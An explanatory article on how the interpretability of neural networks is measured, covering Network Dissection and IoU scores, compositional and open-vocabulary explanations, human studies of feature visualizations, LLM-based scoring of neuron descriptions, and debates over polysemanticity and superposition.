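# Quantitative metrics for neural network interpretability and the benchmarks built on them

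## What does it mean to measure how interpretable a network is?

An interpretability metric gives a numerical score for how well people understand, or an explanation captures, what a neural network computes. Researchers use these metrics to compare networks and to compare methods for explaining them. One of the first, Network Dissection (2017), scored how closely single neurons matched a catalogue of human concepts. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (2025) found no general consensus on how to measure interpretability even for networks that process images.

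A neural network is a calculation done in a series of layers. In a network that labels photographs, the pixels enter as numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function to each sum and passes the results on, until the last layer gives a score for each possible label. The layers in between are called hidden layers. They are made up of neurons, or units, and the number a neuron outputs for a given input is its activation. When the activation is high, researchers say the neuron "fires". In a convolutional network, the standard design for images through most of the 2010s, a unit responds to the same small pattern at every position in the image, so its activation is a map of numbers. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) describes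 such networks as having dozens of layers with hundreds or thousands of units.

A network's weights start out random, and training adjusts them in small steps to lower the loss, a measure of how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. The loss depends only on the predictions, so two sets of weights that reach the same predictions in different ways have the same loss. To learn what a part of the trained network does, researchers can use ablation, which means removing the part, or replacing its activation with some other value, and seeing what changes. If removing a neuron makes the network bad at recognising dogs and at nothing else, that neuron probably has something to do with dogs.

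Accuracy, the share of right answers on examples kept out of training, has the same limitation as the loss. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives the example of a dataset in which the only orange objects are basketballs. A network could learn to label every orange object a basketball and do very well, even on new photographs from the same source. In Lipton's more worrying medical example, a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk, presumably because doctors had treated them more aggressively. This was correct for past patients, but a hospital that used the model to decide who needs urgent care might withhold the treatment that had kept the asthma patients alive. Testing on more records of the same kind would not have exposed the problem, since they contain the same pattern, so somebody had to look at what the model relied on.

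### Transparent networks and transparent companies

"Transparency" can also mean how much a company discloses about its AI. Stanford University (2025) describes an annual index that gives 13 companies a score out of 100 on topics such as training data, risk mitigation and economic impact. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) put the average at 40, down from 58 a year earlier. Some of that fall may be due to new criteria, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* mentions alongside the scores.

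A company could meet every disclosure requirement and still not know how its model arrives at an answer. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* distinguishes opacity that comes from deliberate secrecy, from technical illiteracy, and from the nature and scale of machine learning itself. Publishing a network's weights ends the secrecy. Anyone who downloads them can run, ablate and test the network, but can't tell how it works just by looking at the weights. Interpretability metrics deal with the opacity that remains after publication, and "transparency" from here on means how far people can see and check how a network reaches its outputs.

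*Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from Canada's Vector Institute, notes that many regulations call for transparency, but few define what counts as a sufficient explanation and most do not specify which metrics to use.

### From a picture to a measurement

A popular way to explain a neuron is to make a picture of what activates it. The software starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to increase the neuron's activation. The result, called a feature visualization, can look surprisingly clear. For example, a picture full of dogs' eyes suggests that the neuron detects dogs' eyes.

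*Don't trust your eyes* (2023) showed that someone can rig a network so that its feature visualizations depict anything, such as the Mona Lisa, while the network keeps its accuracy. Rigging is an extreme case, but it shows that the look of a picture is weak evidence. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), which brings measurement theory from the social sciences to AI, calls looking reasonable "face validity". It treats face validity as subjective and says other evidence has to back it up. In its scheme, a researcher starts from a loose concept, narrows it to an explicit definition, builds an instrument that fits the definition, and only then collects numbers.

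A measurement of interpretability has to meet five requirements. The researcher has to say what object the number describes: a neuron, an explanation, a feature (a pattern that a second network has extracted from the activations), a circuit (a small set of components said to carry out one behaviour) or the whole model. Other people have to be able to repeat the procedure. The scale needs a floor, which is the score that guessing would earn, and a ceiling, which is the best possible score. The number needs an estimate of error. Finally, the researcher has to state how the number supports the claim being made.

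Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a test of this sort to evaluate feature visualizations. Ten participants looked at reference images for a unit in an image network, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With feature visualizations, participants were right 82% of the time, give or take 4 points, so the visualizations do help. The margin is two standard errors, roughly the range in which the average would usually land if other people took the same test. But with ordinary photographs that strongly activate the unit, which the researchers had included as a baseline, participants were right 92% of the time, give or take 2 points. They were also faster and more confident with the photographs. Looking at the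 visualizations alone would not have shown that a simpler method works better.

(Picture methods have improved since. *VITAL* (2025) tested a newer one on 58 people, some of whose tasks were harder, such as naming what a generated picture shows, and it came out ahead of its rivals.)

The 50% floor does not always hold. Later researchers used the same kind of test to rank whole networks, and Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, checked the floor for two of them. They replaced the strongly activating reference images with images from the middle of the range, which carry almost no information about the unit. Scores should have dropped to 50%, but they dropped only to 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could still see the weakly activating images and use them to work out what the unit did not respond to. The published scores had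 put ResNet-50 ahead, 83% to 80%, but it scored 23 points above its own floor, while ViT-B/32 scored about 27 points above its own, which reverses the ranking. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) states the general rule that repeating one procedure in two settings is not enough to make both results valid.

Colin and colleagues then built a test in which participants study a feature and click on the spot in a new photograph where they think it fires, so there is no wrong answer to eliminate. A separately computed heatmap gives the feature's strength at every pixel. Let p be the share of the image where the feature is weaker than at the clicked spot, and m the share where it is weaker than its average over the image. A click on a spot of below-average strength scores 0.5 × p/m, and a click on a spot of above-average strength scores 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m)/(1 − m). Scores range from 0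 for the worst possible click to 1 for a perfect one. A click on a spot of average strength always scores 0.5, whether the feature covers a small patch or half the picture. If the feature is weaker than average in 80% of the image, a click on a spot where it is stronger than in 90% of the image scores 0.75.

This scale is much better, but random clicks would not necessarily average 0.5, its reference point. In the example just given, they would average 0.35 by the same formula, and they would average 0.5 only if exactly half the image were cooler than the mean. The heatmap is also an estimate, but when Colin and colleagues rescored the clicks with a second heatmap method, the networks stayed in broadly the same order.

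They also asked people to describe features in words and rate their confidence out of 5. Features from DINOv2, a widely used image model from Meta, received the highest confidence rating of the six networks, 3.68. Yet DINOv2 came last on the clicking test, scoring 71 out of 100 against 86 for the best network, so people's confidence did not match how well they understood its features.

A margin of error covers only the source of variation used to calculate it. The 4-point margin in the Borowski experiment reflects differences between participants, but not how results might vary if the same network were trained again. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that explanations should carry uncertainty estimates, as clinical trials do, and that these should include variation across random starting points, datasets and the researcher's choices of settings.

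The same paper uses the term "estimand/claim mismatch" for cases where the quantity a study estimates (the estimand) does not support the study's claim. For example, a researcher might show that a simple program can read a concept off a network's activations, then report that the network computes with that concept. Ablation can lead to a similar error. If removing a component changes nothing, other pathways may have compensated for the loss, so the result does not show that the component does nothing.

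Advocates of feature visualizations had said that the pictures isolate what *causes* a neuron to fire, which is a stronger claim than that they help people recognise photographs that strongly activate it. The 82% score on the easier recognition test was good evidence for the weaker claim but not for the causal one, so Zimmermann and colleagues tested the causal claim directly. They made two copies of a photograph, covered a different patch in each, and asked people which copy would activate the unit more. People were right 68% of the time (±4) with feature visualizations and 60% of the time (±3) with no reference images, presumably because they guessed that the unit responds to the main object in the scene. Ordinary photographs worked about as well as the visualizations when used as reference images.

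### Who does the testing

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, complained that most evaluation in the field relied on some version of "you'll know it when you see it". They defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something to a human in understandable terms, and sorted tests for it into levels that are still in use.

The most demanding level uses a real task with real experts. If an explanation is supposed to help doctors, the evaluation should measure how many errors doctors make when diagnosing with it and without it. A good comparison, they suggest, is how much an explanation written by another person helps. The next level uses simplified tasks that ordinary people can do. In forward simulation, for example, participants get an input and an explanation and have to predict the model's output, whether or not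 that output is correct. The Borowski test is a task of this kind, for one unit instead of a whole model. The least demanding level uses no people. Instead, a formal property of the model serves as a proxy for understanding, such as how few terms it uses or how small a decision tree is.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider such proxies most appropriate once experiments with people have validated them, or while a method is still too immature to justify a human study. Their main rule is that the claim should match the evaluation. A proxy score supports only a claim about the proxy, so a claim that a tool helps doctors has to be tested with doctors.

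Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers on the subject and counted 128, or 0.7%, that did. The search relied on words in titles and abstracts, so it will have missed some studies, but even a tenfold undercount would bring the figure only to 7%. Many of the 128 were also weak tests, asking little more than whether participants found the method explainable, yes or no.

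Researchers have decent reasons to avoid human studies, which cost money, are open to bias, and are hard to compare with each other. Testing with people also doesn't guarantee validity, as the shifting floor showed.

### One word for several properties

Even if a metric meets all of these requirements, it would be a mistake to call its result *the* interpretability of a network. Lipton argues that the word "interpretability" covers several distinct ideas, which people conflate because they have not said which one they mean.

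A model is simulatable if a person can work through the whole calculation in a reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning by itself. It has algorithmic transparency if people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will settle on a single solution. A model can also be interpretable through post hoc explanations, which accompany the finished model and may be useful without showing how it works. Lipton points out that people are interpretable only in this last sense, because they can give reasons for a decision, but those reasons may have little to do with how their brains reached it.

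A single model can have some of these properties and lack others. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, and its training is well understood. But nobody can hold a linear model with thousands of inputs in mind, so a compact neural network could be more simulatable. A linear model's weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity. Whether the linear model or the neural network is "more interpretable" therefore depends on which property is being compared.

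A single score therefore measures only the property its test covers, not the other properties that make a network interpretable. A network can score high on a test of predicting where a feature fires even if no one could simulate the network by hand. Averaging several scores does not help much, because someone has to choose how much each property counts, and a doctor and an auditor would reasonably choose differently.

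There is mildly encouraging evidence that these properties tend to occur together in practice. In the study by Colin and colleagues, the networks whose features people could locate were mostly also the ones whose features people could describe, with a correlation of 0.84 between the two scores. But the correlation is across only six networks, and both tests concern single features, so it doesn't show whether anyone could follow the network as a whole.

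## How is a neuron scored against human concepts?

The best-known method compares where a neuron fires with where people see a particular thing. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for convolutional image networks. If a neuron fires on the lamps in photographs and hardly anywhere else, it gets a high score for "lamp".

### From activations to a score

The method needs images with the location of each concept already marked. Bau and colleagues merged several existing datasets into one called Broden (for "broadly and densely labelled"), which has 1,197 concepts: scenes, objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though a scene or texture label covers the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black".

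Scoring a neuron takes five steps:

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the neuron's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, counted over all the images together.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its labelled image and mark the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's mask.
4. Compare the neuron's mask with the mask of every concept, using intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two regions divided by the area they cover together.
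5. Label the neuron with the concept that scores highest, and count it as a detector for that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

The score is IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|, where M is the neuron's mask in an image and L is the concept's mask. The sums run over all images with labels of the relevant type, so a neuron can't score high just because the masks happen to overlap in a few images.

Suppose the neuron's mask covers 400 pixels, the concept's mask covers 600, and they share 80. Together they cover 400 + 600 − 80 = 920 pixels, so the IoU is 80/920, or 0.087. This is well above the cut-off, even though only 20% of the neuron's mask lies on the concept and it covers only 13% of the concept's pixels.

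A layer's score is its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts detected by at least one of its units. Five units that detect airplanes add only one to the count. Among standard image networks, ResNet scored higher than VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and networks trained to recognise scenes scored higher than those trained to recognise objects. A network trained to colour in black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which is reassuring because it never received colour images as input.

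However, the count of unique detectors favours layers with more units. When Bau and colleagues widened the last convolutional layer of AlexNet from 256 units to 768, many more unique detectors appeared, while accuracy hardly changed. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) list this among the method's biases in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*. When they divided the count by the number of units in the layer, VGG ranked first instead of ResNet.

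### Do people agree with the labels?

To check the labels, the researchers had people write short descriptions of the units in an AlexNet trained on scenes, and kept the units whose descriptions other raters accepted. New raters then saw 15 images per unit, with the strongly activating patches highlighted, and voted on whether a phrase described most of the patches. The raters did not know whether each phrase came from a person or from Network Dissection.

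| Layer | Units that people could describe | Approval of human labels | Approval of Network Dissection labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 (first) | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 (last) | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels are decent in the last layer and poor in the first, where Broden's colours and textures fit only a minority of the units. Labels for texture units are weak in every layer. Even in the last, raters approved only 39% of the automatic labels for these units, compared with 96% of the human ones. The percentages exclude units that people could not describe.

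The raters saw only patches on which the unit fired, so this check can miss a label that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pictures of two dogs and a cat, but not on pictures of a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. The correct label is "pet", but a rater who saw only the dogs and the cat would approve "animal" as readily. IoU does separate the labels, with "pet" scoring 1, "dog" 0.67 and "animal" 0.5.

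### The rotation experiment

Earlier research had reported that random mixtures of neurons were as interpretable as single neurons. If that were true, there would be little point in labelling single neurons. Bau and colleagues tested the finding on the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of the scene-trained AlexNet.

They multiplied the layer's activations by a random rotation matrix, Q, which turns the 256 numbers at each position into 256 new ones, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. With only two neurons, a dog neuron with activation d and a car neuron with activation c, a 45-degree rotation would give (d + c)/√2 and (c − d)/√2. The first is high for both dogs and cars, so it matches neither concept well. But no information is lost, since d and c can be recovered from the two new numbers.

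After the rotation, the layer had 80% fewer unique detectors. The count fell steadily as the rotation increased. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks, one trained on scenes and one on objects, and the count dropped in both. Single neurons therefore match human concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do.

But the rotation need not change any predictions. The original network computes g(f(x)), where f is everything up to the rotated layer and g is everything after it. Suppose we replace g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which undoes the rotation before applying g. Since Qᵀ is the inverse of Q, g′(Qf(x)) equals g(f(x)) for every image. The two networks therefore have the same outputs and accuracy, but one has a fifth as many unique detectors as the other.

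A network can also learn to use the rotated layer without being given the inverse rotation. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the upper layers from scratch, the network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

So accuracy does not determine this kind of interpretability, and researchers have to measure the two separately. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations to speed up training, had a similar effect on AlexNet. It left accuracy about the same (50.5% against 50.0%) but significantly reduced the number of detectors. Bau and colleagues suspect that it lets the network rotate its layers during training.

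The rotated layer still contains all the information the original did about dogs, cars and lamps, but spread across many units. A low count of detectors is therefore evidence that single neurons do not line up with concepts, not that the network lacks the concepts. The experiment also shows that rotating a layer can remove detectors without reducing accuracy, but an arbitrary network may have no rotation that creates them.

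### Is 0.04 too low?

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) calls the method "impressive in its story but not in its details". The original paper gives no justification for the 0.04 cut-off, and even its best examples reach an IoU of only about 0.3. Only a small fraction of ResNet's units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit.

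Part of this criticism is too harsh, because chance-level IoU is very low here and the highest possible IoU is often far below 1. If a neuron fired on a random 0.5% of pixels, its IoU with a concept covering a share c of the pixels would be about 0.005c/(0.005 + c − 0.005c), which is never more than 0.005. The cut-off is at least eight times that. (The real chance level is somewhat higher, since the method picks the best of 1,197 concepts and activations come in patches.) If a colour covers 10% of all pixels, a neuron whose mask covers 0.5% can score at most 0.05 for it, even if the whole mask lies within that colour.

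A unit can also score low because its activations outline a concept imprecisely. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a slightly different version of the method, with a top-1% threshold and a second network to mark the concepts. One unit scored 0.090 for "airplane", about the same as the worked example above. But a threshold on its peak activation could tell airplanes from other objects in a separate dataset with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

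Bau and colleagues say that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. The activation threshold matters more. When Zhou and colleagues loosened it, a unit that responded to paintings and another that responded to horses both got the label "brown".

### The list of concepts

A neuron can only get a label from the list. Broden has no entry for the corner of a room, so a perfect room-corner detector would score badly, and so might a neuron that fires only on the legs of wooden stools.

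Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended the list of concepts by joining them into formulas with AND, OR and NOT. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they used beam search, which repeatedly extends each of the ten best formulas so far with every other concept and keeps the ten best results. Network Dissection labels one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05, but the unit responds to sports fields in general. Its ten-concept formula, which includes pitches, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, scores 0.17. Across a layer of 512 units, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with ten.

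Mu and Andreas also inspected 128 of the units by hand. They judged that 69% had learned some meaningful combination, such as "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which picks out vertical rails. The other 31% were polysemantic, meaning they responded to things with no apparent connection.

A higher IoU can go with better or worse model performance. In a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another, neurons with higher IoU tended to be active on inputs where the model did worse (a correlation of −0.60). Many of these high-IoU neurons followed crude rules, such as firing when the second sentence contained the word "sleeping". In the image network, the correlation was positive, at 0.31.

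The problem with compositional explanations is that researchers judge them by the same score the search maximises. Longer formulas almost always score higher. In *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units*, Makinwa, La Rosa and Capobianco (2021) found that three-concept formulas had a higher IoU than single concepts for 99.8% of the units in a ResNet-18. They proposed a different measure, detection accuracy. It takes the images that contain what the explanation describes and gives the share in which the unit fires on some part of it. If 50 images contain a sports field and the unit fires somewhere on the field in 30 of them, its detection accuracy is 0.6. By this measure, the longer formulas scored higher for only 43% of units.

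Detection accuracy has the opposite bias, though. When Makinwa and colleagues used it to choose among the formulas in the beam, 438 of the 512 units ended up with a single concept, and the scores tracked the network's accuracy less closely than before. They recommend it only for deciding when to stop lengthening a formula. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in a similar measure, the share of a concept's examples on which the neuron fires. For the pet neuron, "dog" gets a perfect score because the neuron fires on every dog.

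Researchers ran 18 measures through two checks. One deletes half of the correct labels at random and the other adds an equal number of wrong ones, and a sound measure's score should fall in both cases. Only five measures passed both checks, including IoU. But IoU was worse than plain correlation between activation and concept at picking the right label for neurons whose function the researchers already knew, scoring 0.81 out of 1 compared with 0.88. This is probably because IoU ignores how strongly the neuron fires and records only whether it passed the threshold.

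### Newer versions of the method

Researchers were still refining IoU-based labels in 2025 and 2026. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, developed a search that always finds the best formula of a given length. Beam search had missed this formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet. The optimal formulas raise IoU only slightly (from 0.073 to 0.077 on average for the affected ResNet units), but they can change a label's meaning. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit does not respond to ball pits in dining rooms. The dataset has no such images, so this was untested. The optimal formula applies the exception only to flowers. La Rosa and Gilpin still treat units with an IoU below 0.04 as uninterpretable.

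Their companion paper, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, removes the fixed list. The user types in any concepts, and a segmentation model (a network that outlines objects in images) marks them. This matters most for specialised networks. When the researchers scored a bird species classifier on human-labelled everyday scenes, some of its units matched "pool table" with an IoU of 0.328 and "car" with 0.22. These scores are high for the field, but the matches are useless for explaining a network that classifies birds. With bird photographs and bird concepts, 100 participants rated the explanations' relevance at 4.30 out of 5, up from 1.51.

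The labels given to neurons still depend on who or what does the annotation. On a network with both kinds of annotation, explanations based on human and machine annotations shared only 56% of their concepts for the strongest activations. Some differences are trivial, such as "CD player" versus "video player", but others are not.

The top 0.5% of activations also shows only a small part of what a neuron does. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) extended the scoring to several ranges of activation, and La Rosa and Gilpin use five. IoUs from different ranges are not comparable. In their tests on a scene network, the average IoU was 0.21 for the lowest range and 0.08 for the highest, yet the explanations for the lowest range were often defaults like "building" or "person" that the search settles on when no concept really matches. Weak activations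 presumably cover large areas, which overlap large objects by chance.

### Does the network use the concept?

None of these scores can show that a neuron labelled "airplane" helps the network recognise airplanes. Freiesleben proposes that a unit represents a concept only if it fires when the concept is present and removing or altering the unit changes how the network uses the concept in its predictions. IoU covers only the first condition, so testing the second requires ablation.

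Early ablation results were mixed. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reported that removing one unit rarely changes overall accuracy much but significantly lowers accuracy for some classes. Freiesleben puts the average loss for a class at around 8% and calls this unconvincing. In ResNet, up to 37 units are labeled "airplane", and he expects removing all of them to have little effect.

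That now looks too pessimistic, at least for groups of units. In their 2020 experiments, Bau and colleagues took a scene network with 512 units in its last convolutional layer and set the outputs of chosen units to zero. The four units that mattered most for "ski resort" were labeled snow, mountain, house and tree. Removing them cut the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4% to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all 365 scene types fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%. When they repeated this for every scene type, removing the 20 units that mattered most to each, accuracy on that type fell to 53.0% on average. Units that mattered to many scene types also tended to have higher IoUs.

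However, the researchers chose these units by how much damage removing them did, not by their labels. A stricter test would remove every "snow" unit and check whether the network can still recognise snow. The researchers came closer to this test with a network that generates pictures of churches. Removing 20 tree units erased more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. Switching on 20 door units added doors to buildings, but not to the sky.

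Some recent work includes a causal test in the score. In the master's thesis *Beyond Anecdotal Evidence*, Bocini (2025) rated ten neurons in the image model CLIP on how selectively they fire, how much the model's output shifts when their activation is set to zero or doubled, how stable they are when the image is altered, and whether people recognise the concept. Selectivity was almost exactly 1 for all ten, so it could not rank them, but this is unsurprising because Bocini had picked them for their high selectivity. The average of the four scores varied by about 14% of its mean, though ten neurons is a small sample.

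Other researchers apply the same scoring to directions in a layer, which are weighted mixtures of neurons. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, search for directions that pick out concepts better than individual neurons do. They use Network Dissection to name each direction, then nudge the activations along a paired direction to see whether the predictions change. This is a sensible response to the rotation experiment, since a well-chosen mixture can be a good detector even though a random one usually isn't.

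All of these methods need masks that mark where a concept appears in an image. *CoSy* (2024) points out that Network Dissection and compositional explanations both have this requirement and apply mainly to convolutional networks. For most other networks, researchers now use a language model to describe each neuron.

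## What share of a modern network's neurons can be described?

For language models, estimates range from about 1.7% in 2023 to roughly 90% in 2026. Both figures appear in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire who also worked on the 2023 estimate. The figures come from different networks and tests, so they can't be compared directly.

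A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its layers contain attention, which moves information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately. The neurons discussed here are the hidden units of the MLPs, and each outputs one number per token. No dataset like Broden labels every concept that a text might contain, so researchers have a language model describe each neuron and then test the description.

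### How to score a description

Bills, Cammarata, Mossing and colleagues introduced the standard test at OpenAI in *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023). They used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 MLP neurons in GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model from 2019. The test has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives passages marked with the neuron's activation at each token, and writes a short description.
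2. GPT-4 then receives only the description and some other passages, and predicts the activation at each token. This is called simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations and the real ones.

Suppose the description is "ships and harbours", and the test passage is five tokens long:

| | The | old | ship | left | harbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 9 | 2 | 3 |
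| Simulated activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

Both rows average 3. Multiplying each pair's distances from 3 and adding the products gives 60. The squared distances add up to 50 for one row and 80 for the other. The correlation is therefore 60/√(50 × 80), or 0.95, which is excellent.

But suppose the neuron also responds to cars, and its activations for "He parked his old car" are 0, 3, 1, 2 and 9. The simulator predicts 0 for all five tokens from the same description. The correlation over all ten tokens falls to 60/√(100 × 102.5), or 0.59. The description still predicts the neuron's response to ships as well as before, but it covers only half of what the neuron does.

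In the 2023 study, about 1.7% of neurons had descriptions that scored above 0.7, which corresponds to explaining roughly half the variance in activation. This measure, which Cammarata calls the project's most generous, used both random passages and passages that activated the neuron strongly. On random passages alone, only about 0.2% of neurons scored above 0.7, since random text rarely makes a neuron fire strongly and the simulator has to predict small fluctuations instead.

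A comprehensible neuron can still get a low score, because GPT-4 may have written a bad description of it or failed to apply a good one. But other evidence from the time was just as discouraging. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) used a rubric to rate neurons in a small one-layer model, and the median neuron scored 0 out of 14. By Cammarata's account, a score of 0 means that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about the neuron.

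Researchers now use several other tests, including detection, in which a judge model gets the description and a set of passages and picks out the ones that make the neuron fire. Detection takes less compute than simulation because the judge makes only one decision per passage, but the judge can be right without identifying which word the neuron responds to or how strongly. Overly broad descriptions can also score well if the other passages are random. For example, if a neuron responds to pets but is described as responding to "animals", the judge will still do well because few random passages mention animals of any kind.

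In another test, a model writes new text that should activate the neuron. The text did not exist when the model wrote the description, so this is a real prediction. However, descriptions that are too narrow can still pass. "Dogs" would pass for the pet neuron, since text about dogs activates it. Using both tests is therefore much better than using either one alone.

These tests all concern what makes a neuron fire. To find out what the firing does, researchers have to change the activation and measure the effect on the model's output.

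### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

In 2023 the usual explanation for the low scores was that most neurons are polysemantic. AISafety.info's *what are polysemantic neurons* gives the famous example of an image-network neuron that fires on cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It treats these as unrelated features that happen to share a neuron.

Superposition is the theory that this happens because a network represents more features than it has neurons, giving each feature its own direction in the space of activations. A layer with n neurons has room for only n exactly perpendicular directions, but for many more that are nearly perpendicular.

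Superposition can represent three features with only two neurons. For example, the features can be the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The network reads the first feature by multiplying the activations by (1, 0), adding the products, and replacing a negative sum with 0. The result is 1 if only the first feature is present. If only the second or third is present, the sum is −0.5, which becomes 0. The second neuron has no single meaning, because it is positive for one feature and negative for another. When the first and second features are both present, they interfere, and the reading for the first is 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when each feature is rare.

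If networks are built like this, describing neurons one at a time is close to hopeless. Many researchers drew that conclusion and turned to sparse autoencoders, which are second networks meant to recover the hidden features.

Polysemanticity is an observation, and superposition is only one explanation for it. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* describes three others. The features may be perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons, the network may represent them non-linearly, or it may compose its representations without having distinct features. The rotation experiment on AlexNet is an example of the first, since rotation mixes neurons even in a layer that has enough of them for every feature to have its own.

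### The case that networks are "already clean"

Cammarata helped produce the theory's best-known evidence and now thinks the researchers misread it. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah studied the image network InceptionV1 (GoogLeNet) and found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this to mean that the network stored the car in a combination of neurons for later layers to read out. According to Cammarata's essay, nothing in the network reads out that combination, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit with the required structure.

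When researchers first studied InceptionV1, they found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata later trained a version with ordinary architectural improvements, of a kind designed to help deep layers learn, while keeping the network's size and training data the same. In that version, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons are "easily interpretable". Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Smaller versions had coarser neurons, such as one for many kinds of car, while larger versions had separate neurons for specific cars.

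This is good evidence that a shortage of neurons didn't cause that layer's mess. The repaired network had no more room than the original, and shrinking it didn't make it combine unrelated things. But "easily interpretable" is a looser standard than a simulation score, and a convincing explanation of a neuron can still be wrong. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, Cammarata now attributes one neuron's response to both cars and cats to a V shape they share. That is plausible, but many pairs of objects share some shape. The explanation would be more convincing if V shapes that belong to neither a car nor a cat also activated the neuron.

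However, a network's neurons are not always the best units for describing it. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components, the mixtures of neurons that account for most of the variation in activation. The principal components gave a more complete account of the network and were easier to interpret. This result is compatible with the rotation experiment, which only showed that neurons did better than *random* mixtures. It is also compatible with Cammarata's view that newer architectures are cleaner, since AlexNet dates from 2012.

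### One main job

The essay's preliminary estimates for language models come from Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

A neuron in these models has two poles, which are the positive and negative signs of its activation. The neuron computes two weighted sums of its input, g and u, and its activation is h = SiLU(g) × u. SiLU(g) is roughly g when g is large and close to zero when g is very negative, so g acts as a gate. When the gate is open, h is positive or negative depending on u. Cammarata counts the two poles separately, so a neuron could have a different job at each. If 90% of poles have one main job, and the two poles of a neuron are independent, both poles would each have one main job in 81% of neurons.

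The estimate also depends on how strong an activation must be to count. One neuron responds strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. It can be described as a *Titanic* neuron if only strong activations count, but including the weaker ones makes the description longer and vaguer. Cammarata acknowledges this problem and the difficulty of deciding what counts as one thing, and warns against treating the number as precise. Based on strong activations alone, in small samples, Cammarata puts the share of neurons that are not arbitrary mixtures closer to 97%.

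The essay attributes most of the remaining mixtures to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that detects one pattern comes to detect related ones during training. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then also came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw the neuron only after training would probably call it polysemantic.

This account of how odd combinations arise is interesting, but it makes the 90% harder to interpret. A chain of small, reasonable steps can connect things that have little to do with each other, and a generous enough judge could call any such chain a single job. Cammarata thinks the line between one job and several matters little in interpretability, and that the reason things share a neuron matters far more. That seems right for understanding how networks learn, but a count of describable neurons depends heavily on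 where the line is drawn.

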